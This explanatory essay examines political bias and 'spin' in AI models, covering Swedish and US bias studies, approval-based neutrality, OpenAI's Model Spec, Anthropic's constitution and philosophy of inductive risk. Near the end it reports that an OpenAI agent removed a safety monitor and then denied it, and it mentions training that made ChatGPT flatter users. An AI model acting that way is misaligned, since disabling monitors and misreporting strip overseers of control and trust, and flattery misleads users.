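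The largest of these tests comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September 2026. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, argue that voters seldom ask a chatbot for its ideology and more often ask it to write something. They took 107 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, such as a tax on aviation, and combined each with 77 writing tasks based on real requests. Every combination came in a neutral, a supportive and an opposed version. Six models wrote

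$$107 \times 77 \times 3 \times 6 = 148{,}302$$

texts in Swedish, and the researchers compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament.

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral behaved similarly, while ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent texts more often. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's differences to Musk's stated wish to bring it closer to his own views. When a prompt asked for an argument for or against a proposal, the models largely complied.

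The researchers say the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. Fisher and colleagues would point out that the middle is also a position, and that it moves. A text that seems moderate in Stockholm might strike a reader in Texas as left-wing.

### Why the results conflict

A reader could reasonably conclude from these studies either that ChatGPT is fairly neutral or that it leans clearly to the left. The results for Grok are even more confusing. The last row below covers the October 2026 experiment in which researchers told models to name a candidate in US races without hedging.

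| Test | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: equal help for both sides | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Schaul: arguments offered on political questions | Mostly left-leaning | More often left-leaning than right-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues: Swedish writing tasks | Often neutral or ambivalent | Unlike the others on migration, crime and gender |
| Forced choice of a candidate | Chose a Democrat in 75% of answers | Chose a Republican in 66% of answers |

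Some of the conflict comes from differences between model versions, countries and settings. But the tests would probably give conflicting results even for a single model, because they measure different behaviour. A model may write equally well for both parties and still pick one of them when forced to choose. Anthropic's test measures how well a model writes for each side, the forced-choice test measures which side it picks, and the Post's test measures which arguments it offers when nobody has asked it to take a side.

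Which result matters depends on what a person asks for. A debating coach who wants the best case for and against rent caps should look at even-handedness scores. A tenant who asks whether rent caps work is relying on the model's default answer, and an even-handedness score is little help in judging that. Forced-choice results matter least to ordinary users, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to choose. But a lean that appears when a model is forced to choose could still affect which facts it mentions first, so researchers have a reason to check its ordinary answers.

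An agency that buys a model under the federal rule faces the same choice. The OMB memorandum suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is Anthropic's method. A model could pass such a test by helping both parties equally, but still lean to one side whenever a member of the public asks an open question.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes to define neutrality by how people on each side of a dispute judge an answer. Under his standard of *maximum equal approval*, both sides should approve of the answer equally, and as much as possible. If *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) are the shares of each side who approve of answer *x*, the neutral answer is the one that solves

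$$\max_x \; A(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x) = B(x)$$

Approval should be high as well as equal on both sides, because a refusal might annoy everyone equally. Suppose 30% of people on each side of the argument about rent caps approve of a refusal. An answer that explains how caps help sitting tenants and how they can discourage building might win the approval of 70% on each side, so it would be the better neutral answer. Companies could apply this test without locating the political centre, by collecting ratings much as Westwood and his colleagues did.

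The standard runs into trouble when one side is wrong about a fact. Many Americans believe that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Recounts, audits and court cases found no fraud on that scale. Suppose an assistant could give one of three answers to someone who asks about it, with these invented approval rates:

| Answer | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve |
|---|---|---|
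| No, and only fools believe it | 75% | 10% |
| No, and here is how officials and courts checked | 90% | 45% |
| The evidence is mixed, and we may never know | 50% | 50% |

Maximum equal approval selects the third answer, which is false. Choosing the answer with the highest approval on the less satisfied side selects it too, since 50% is more than 45%. If approval depends only on what people already believe, the assistant will give the same answer whether or not there was fraud, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

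The natural repair is to put accuracy first and use approval only to choose among accurate answers:

$$\max_{x \text{ accurate}} \; \min\{A(x), B(x)\}$$

This selects the second answer, which corrects the mistake without insulting people who made it. The answer no longer needs equal approval from each side, and it shouldn't, because people who hold a false belief usually like the truth less than people who don't. Asking raters whether an answer treats their side fairly, instead of whether they agree with it, might narrow the gap in ratings.

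But the repair requires someone to decide which answers are accurate. That is fairly easy for the 2020 election and much harder for the effect of immigration on wages, where the parties also disagree about whom to believe. Raters could also withhold approval from answers they find acceptable, to push the wording toward their side. In a country like Sweden, with eight parties in parliament, an answer that satisfies everyone may be too bland to be useful.

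Approval can also reveal omissions that a sentence-by-sentence fact-check misses, because people who know the best argument for their own side will notice if it is left out. A landlord who had read several studies against rent caps would give a low rating to an answer that cited only studies in favour.

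## Written values for AI models: is an answer without spin possible?

People can rate only the answers a model gives them, after its maker has trained it to favour some kinds of answer over others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long statements of what they want from their models. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the latest version, dated 29 October 2026. Anthropic published its own, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. *Claude’s constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Askell wrote most of the text, and several Claude models contributed. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be, according to a passage that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude's Constitutional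 Structure*.

The Spec consists mainly of rules about how to act, while the constitution emphasises character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October revision widened this contrast by dropping sections on loving humanity and being curious. He finds the new Spec otherwise much like the old one in philosophy and practice, so the worked examples in earlier versions are still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

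### What each company asks for

Both companies forbid misleading people with true statements as well as false ones. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie or actively deceive anyone, and it counts white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. An early 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, tells models not to lie "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". The October 2025 version lists selective emphasis among the ways a model might improperly steer a user (OpenAI, 2025). So if the tenant asked an assistant whether her landlord had treated her fairly, neither company would want it to mention the new locks and the repainted hall but leave out the deposit. It could still argue the landlord's side if someone asked it to.

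OpenAI and Anthropic differ over whether a model may lie to protect a secret. Developers often give a model confidential instructions, and both companies let it decline to reveal them. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a model told never to use the word "delve" should refuse to discuss its instructions if a user asks about that word, and should not answer "no". But some trick questions are worded so that even a refusal gives the secret away, and OpenAI allowed a lie as a last resort in those cases. Anthropic makes no such exception. The difference will seldom affect anyone, but it matters to a user who asks whether the assistant has instructions to favour a product, because a "no" is better evidence from a model that may refuse to answer but may not lie.

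Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should answer a contested factual question with the position that has the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, it should generally describe the laws and the main views without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule doesn't specify which of these should count for more when they conflict, as they would for a back pain remedy that was very popular but almost untested.

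The new version keeps objectivity as a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. If ChatGPT followed this, it would not recommend a Democrat just because its memory suggested that the user was one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August update that also clarified how a model should handle false premises. If the tenant asks how much interest her landlord owes for missing a deadline that he actually met, the assistant has to address the deadline before the interest.

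Anthropic sets similar defaults. It wants Claude to give balanced information where people genuinely disagree and not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but also to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't welcome it.

Both companies also limit how a model may influence what people believe. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI wrote that the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The new version lets a model go somewhat beyond the literal question by raising information or consequences a user has overlooked and helping her reflect, but the model should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. Anthropic suggests testing whether influence has become manipulation by asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it was influencing the person. The constitution also allows that people may reasonably rely on an AI they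 can't check, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to whether it is. This is very close to Jennifer Lackey's middle position on testimony.

### Has training removed the leaning or hidden it?

Anthropic also trains Claude to handle politics by rewarding answers that fit a list of written traits. It has published several that it has used since early 2024, all written as Claude describing itself. In one, Claude tries to answer so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In others, it discusses subjects like abortion and gun control without giving personal opinions, respects traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, and avoids rhetoric that could unduly alter anyone's politics. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the list. Developers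 who build on Claude don't have to keep these standards and can configure it to reflect their own views.

According to another trait, it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. But Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy on every topic. If a user gives a wrong figure for crime by immigrants, Claude should presumably correct it and leave her to decide what follows, even though a strict reading of the trait would rule out the correction.

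The trait about being unidentifiable concerns how an answer looks to its reader. A model could satisfy it by having no political leaning, or by having one that never shows. A leaning, like the slight bias towards one of two phones described earlier, can also be too weak to notice in one answer but clear to an auditor who collects enough answers.

A hidden leaning may also appear in situations that training did not cover. When researchers in October 2026 forced two models to name a candidate, OpenAI's chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had reached its model through the API, so their results don't represent the answers that ChatGPT's users get. That is a fair objection to the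 study as a description of ChatGPT. It doesn't show that the underlying model has no leaning, since ChatGPT's refusal to choose would look the same either way. (The choices may also owe more to the websites each model found than to any settled preference.)

A user loses nothing by not knowing about a model's leaning if training keeps it out of the model's choice of facts as well as its wording, just as a football referee can support one of the teams as long as it never affects a decision. But if training cleans up only the wording, the user is worse off than before, because a loaded phrase would at least have warned her to look for what was missing. There is some reason to fear this outcome, because a grader who reads one answer at a time will easily spot a stated opinion or a partisan word but often won't know that the answer left out a study. Training may therefore remove the signs of a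 leaning more thoroughly than the leaning itself. Anthropic's tests catch some of what such a grader would miss by comparing answers to opposite requests.

Declining to give an opinion is not spin, since it doesn't push the user towards any conclusion, but denying that one has an opinion is different. The constitution allows Claude to decline to share its view on a contested topic while acknowledging that it has one. In the October 2025 Spec, an approved reply to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have opinions at all, but if a model consistently picks the same side whenever someone makes it choose, Anthropic's wording seems more candid.

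### How sure is sure enough?

Even if a company removed every political leaning from a model, the model would still have to state some things flatly and hold back on others. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that nobody can make that choice without values. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

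This is the argument from inductive risk, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *C*₁ the cost of asserting it if it is false, and *C*₂ the cost of withholding it if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*₁, and withholding it has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Asserting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

$$p \ge \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

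Suppose two people ask an assistant whether they can safely take a certain painkiller with their allergy tablets. On the evidence, the combination is 95% likely to be safe. If it isn't, it will make them very dizzy for a few hours. One of them is at home in bed with a bad back. For him, false reassurance would be nine times as bad as going without the painkiller needlessly, so the assistant should tell him the combination is safe if that is at least 90% likely. The other is about to drive a bus. For her, false reassurance would be 99 times as bad, so the threshold is 99%. The assistant should therefore say "yes, that's safe" to him but not to her, although the evidence is the same.

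The rule for guessing on a test that penalises wrong answers has the same form, with the penalty replacing the harm of a real mistake. A company that chooses such a test to train a model therefore makes a value judgement about how bad errors are, though nobody would call that judgement political.

A company's risks can also differ from the user's. If the man in bed takes the painkiller on the assistant's advice and falls, he may sue. If the assistant tells him to ask a pharmacist and he has a miserable night, he almost certainly won't. The company might therefore train the model as though the ratio were 99 to 1 for everyone. Every sentence the model wrote would be true, but the company's interest would have determined what it told the man. This may partly explain why, in a test described earlier, models gave less help to patients than to doctors with the same problem.

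### Could a model just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They should work out how probable each one is and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. People may use one hypothesis to make many decisions with different consequences, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. The painkiller example supports Jeffrey's view. If the assistant says "about 95% likely to be safe, and if it isn't, you'll be very dizzy", the man in bed can take the tablet and the driver can wait until after her shift, without either having to accept the assistant's view of what matters.

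Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey's side can reasonably answer that being 95% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. A weather forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain, and others can check how often it rains on days with that forecast, without anyone asking what harm would follow if the true figure were 69%.

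Heather Douglas's work makes a stronger reply possible. In a 2000 paper on inductive risk, she discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Researchers had to classify each borderline slide before they could calculate a probability. Classifying doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms, while classifying them as tumour-free misses more real dangers. So the consequences of error can affect the data used to calculate the probability.

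The same thing can happen with the painkiller. Suppose the assistant arrived at 95% after leaving out a doctor's report that a patient fainted after taking both medicines, since the patient may have had a virus. If the assistant counted the report, the probability would fall to 88%, which is below even the bedridden man's threshold of 90%. Ideally the assistant would give the report partial weight, but it has to choose how much, often with little evidence to guide it. It also can't attach a probability to every statement. When it answers a question about two medicines, it assumes that the labels are accurate, the trials took place and "dizzy" means the same thing in every trial. It has to treat most of this as settled to write anything readable.

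Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 without requiring a precise probability for everything. He argued that scientists can hedge their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. The threshold formula helps to show why this works. Rearranged, it tells the assistant to assert a claim as long as

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} \le \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 95%, the right-hand side is 19, so people whose cost ratios lie on either side of 19 to 1 should hear different answers. Suppose the assistant instead says that none of the four published trials found a problem, but one doctor has reported a patient fainting. It might be 99.9% sure of that, which raises the right-hand side to 999. The driver and the man in bed are then both well within the limit, and nobody has to set the ratio carefully, because any remotely normal ratio gives the same result.

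This is the most useful reply for an assistant, but the hedged answer still involves a choice about what to include. "None of the four trials found a problem" sounds reassuring and "one patient has fainted" sounds alarming, so an assistant that gave only one of them could mislead even though both are beyond reasonable doubt. An assistant that gave both would still have decided that fainting was worth mentioning and that a report of dry mouth wasn't. Hedging removes much of the value judgement about whether a claim is certain enough, but the assistant still has to judge which claims a person needs.

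### What people trust scientists to do

If experts can't avoid weighing errors, a layperson who trusts them is also trusting how they do it. Torsten Wilholt made this argument about scientists in "Epistemic Trust in Science" (2013). His solution is that scientists share conventions, such as the usual 5% level for statistical significance. Another figure might have worked as well, but because everyone uses the same one, a chemist can judge how far to rely on a stranger's result without knowing how much that stranger fears a false alarm.

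In an earlier paper, Wilholt used this idea to explain what is wrong with biased research. Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen, used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. The researchers may have reported every measurement accurately, but their choice of rat made it much more likely that a harmful chemical would look harmless, and other scientists would not have expected this. No comparable convention exists for AI assistants. A user doesn't know whether "this is safe" means 90% or 99.9% certain, and the meaning may differ between ChatGPT and Claude. Companies could agree, for instance, that a model should state medical facts flatly only if such statements are right at least 99% of the time, and outsiders could then test whether models met that standard.

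Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus (2019) ask for more than a shared convention. They distinguish *basic* trust, which requires scientists to honestly report the results of reliable research, from *enhanced* trust, which also requires them to have weighed the risks of error in a way that fits the public's view of those risks. People who live near a chemical plant, for example, may care much more about a missed danger than about a false alarm. If the scientists cared more about false alarms, those people would have reason to hesitate to trust even honest and competent work.

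An obvious difficulty is that people who live near the plant and people who work in it may weigh the same errors in opposite ways, while a scientific panel can publish only one report. Stephen John suggested in 2015 that scientists who address a mixed public should therefore keep to fixed, high standards, so that even people with a lot to lose can rely on whatever the scientists assert. Everyone else then hears less than would be useful to them.

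An assistant is in a better position than the panel because it usually answers one person at a time and can ask whether she is about to drive. This is consistent with the earlier rule that a user's beliefs and wishes should not change the answer to a question of fact. The driver and the man in bed should both hear 95% if they ask for the probability, but the assistant can say "go ahead" to one and not the other. This works only if the user knows what an error would mean for her, and she may never have thought about being dizzy at the wheel. The assistant should also not guess her attitude to risk from her politics. On political questions, people disagree about which error is worse. A landlord and a tenant, for example, will disagree about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the harm rent caps do. There the assistant does better to follow Jeffrey and Betz by giving the evidence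 and its uncertainty and leaving the threshold to the reader.

### Five things "no spin" could mean

An assistant cannot answer without any values, because it needs some view of which errors matter and which facts are worth mentioning, as the painkiller example showed. People who ask for an answer without spin sometimes want one with no values in it, because landlords and tenants could then use the same assistant as they use the same thermometer, without wondering whose side it was on. But staying neutral is also a choice. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models may remain neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* objected to an earlier version of this policy, arguing that giving up such protections is itself a political stance. OpenAI evidently accepts that neutrality has moral limits, since it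 made exceptions for slavery and genocide.

Others want an assistant to have an *equal effect on all sides*. The best argument for this is that so many people use the same few assistants. A small push in the same direction across millions of conversations could possibly change an election, which one newspaper columnist is unlikely to do, and nobody voted to give a company that power. But requiring answers to have an equal effect conflicts with telling the truth. Suppose a good new study finds that rent caps in one city reduced building by a third. Reporting it helps one side. To keep its effect equal, an assistant would have to leave out the study or search for something unflattering about the side it helps, which is roughly what people mean when they complain of spin.

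A third possibility is to apply *the same standards to opposing claims*. The evidence can then favour either side, and outsiders can test whether an assistant does this by reversing the results of invented studies and checking that its conclusion reverses too. Inductive risk complicates this. A sensible pharmacist advising the bus driver needs 99% confidence before she says "these medicines are safe together", but a 5% chance of danger is enough for her to make the opposing claim, "these medicines may be dangerous together". The standards for judging evidence, such as what counts as a good trial, should therefore stay the same for both claims. The threshold for asserting each claim may differ, as long as the difference comes from what is at stake for the user and not from which answer the assistant or its owner prefers.

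*No aim for the user's beliefs except accuracy* comes closest to what makes spin objectionable, because someone who spins is trying to move a hearer for a reason other than the truth. OpenAI's ban on agendas fits this reading, as does the commitment in its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time on the site. But this reading would allow an assistant to pursue accurate beliefs by dishonest means. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in a million, and an assistant expects that a nervous parent who hears this will believe the risk is one in a thousand. If it says nothing, the parent's overall view of the vaccine may well end up more accurate. But it would have managed her beliefs without her knowledge, and if she found out, she would have good reason to doubt its silence on other subjects. The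 reading therefore needs a second condition, that the assistant pursue accuracy by giving people the evidence. Even then, it won't prevent an unintended slant, such as one that a model picks up from its training text.

On the remaining reading, an assistant may have values if its maker has disclosed them. Disclosure at least lets people object to those values. Without the published traits, nobody outside Anthropic could argue about whether Claude should try to be politically unidentifiable. The familiar weakness of disclosure is that readers seldom discount a source's claims enough even when they know about its interest in the matter, and few will read a 187-page rulebook before asking an assistant about a deposit.

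Stephen John argued in a 2018 paper in *Social Epistemology* that openness can lead people to distrust experts who deserve their trust, because true information can mislead those who judge it by a mistaken standard. Many people have a false picture of science in which real scientists never disagree, exercise judgement or care how their work is received. In 2009, somebody leaked the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Several inquiries found no fraud, but readers with that picture of science saw ordinary researchers arguing and making choices, and concluded that something was wrong.

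Some experimental evidence supports this. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) showed people statements by an imaginary scientist about bisphenol A. Their results suggest that acknowledging values can make a scientist less credible, although the effect depended on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. A user who believes that a trustworthy assistant has no values might react the same way to Anthropic's list of traits. She might then switch to a rival that publishes nothing about its values, although it has at least as many and she knows less about them.

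John's argument is a good reason for companies to disclose their values carefully, but a poor reason to keep them secret. His scientists already deserve trust, and the discipline around them gives some assurance of that. Users have much less assurance about a company, and one with something to hide could use his argument to justify secrecy. If trustworthy and untrustworthy companies both kept their values secret, the secrecy wouldn't help users tell them apart. It would be better to correct the false picture. A company could explain, beside the answer about the painkiller, that the assistant holds back unless it is 99% sure because a mistake could hurt someone. Most people would probably find that reassuring.

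### Whether honesty has to be trained in

A model that has learned only to predict text has no particular tendency to be honest. That text includes encyclopaedias, but also advertisements, propaganda and letters from fraudsters, and accurately predicting a fraudster's next sentence often means predicting a lie. Post-training has to make the model answer as an honest adviser would. If a company could remove every value from a model, it would remove honesty too, and the model would be less trustworthy.

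A thermometer is accurate without valuing the truth, and training a model to give correct answers may likewise be enough for questions with an answer key, such as the date of an election. But honesty also involves deciding whether to volunteer a fact nobody asked for, whether to admit a mistake the user hasn't noticed, and what to do when the truth will hurt. Training for correct answers doesn't settle these questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* mentions balancing honesty with compassion as one of the difficult trade-offs on which it offers advice.

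Suppose a woman asks whether an earlier scan would have saved her father, and it probably would have. Under the constitution, Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame it kindly, but may not mislead her. It could truthfully tell her that few doctors would have ordered a scan for his symptoms, which may comfort her. This would be ordinary tact if Claude also answered her question, but spin with a kind motive if Claude said it so that she would conclude that nothing could have saved him. A company that trains a model has to decide how to reward each of these answers, and people equally committed to honesty might draw the line between tact and spin in slightly different places.

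So honesty is a value, and not everyone ranks it equally high, but it differs from the values people worry about. Someone who favours rent caps and lets that influence her reading of the evidence will tend to find that they work. Someone who values honesty will report what the evidence shows, whether or not it favours rent caps. Douglas makes a related distinction in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She thinks values may play an *indirect* role, by helping to decide how much evidence is enough, but not a *direct* role, in which wanting a claim to be true counts as a reason to accept it. An assistant uses values indirectly when it is more careful with the bus driver, and directly when it plays down a study because the assistant's owner dislikes the result.

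Anthropic also gives honesty high priority because it thinks Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" for Claude than for a human (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). A person's white lie about a haircut deceives one friend, but a model in the habit of telling white lies would tell them in a great many conversations, and users who knew this would have to discount its praise even when it was deserved.

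However, a model doesn't become honest just because a document says it should be. Raters and graders can reward only what looks honest to them, and training on users' approval has already made one version of ChatGPT flatter people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI said, the week before it published the new Spec, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which it has called partly a description and partly a target. Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Claude's constitution* and promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the safety documents that accompany new models. A user deciding whether to believe Claude would learn more from those reports than from the constitution,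 provided that Anthropic looks hard for the departures and publishes the embarrassing ones.
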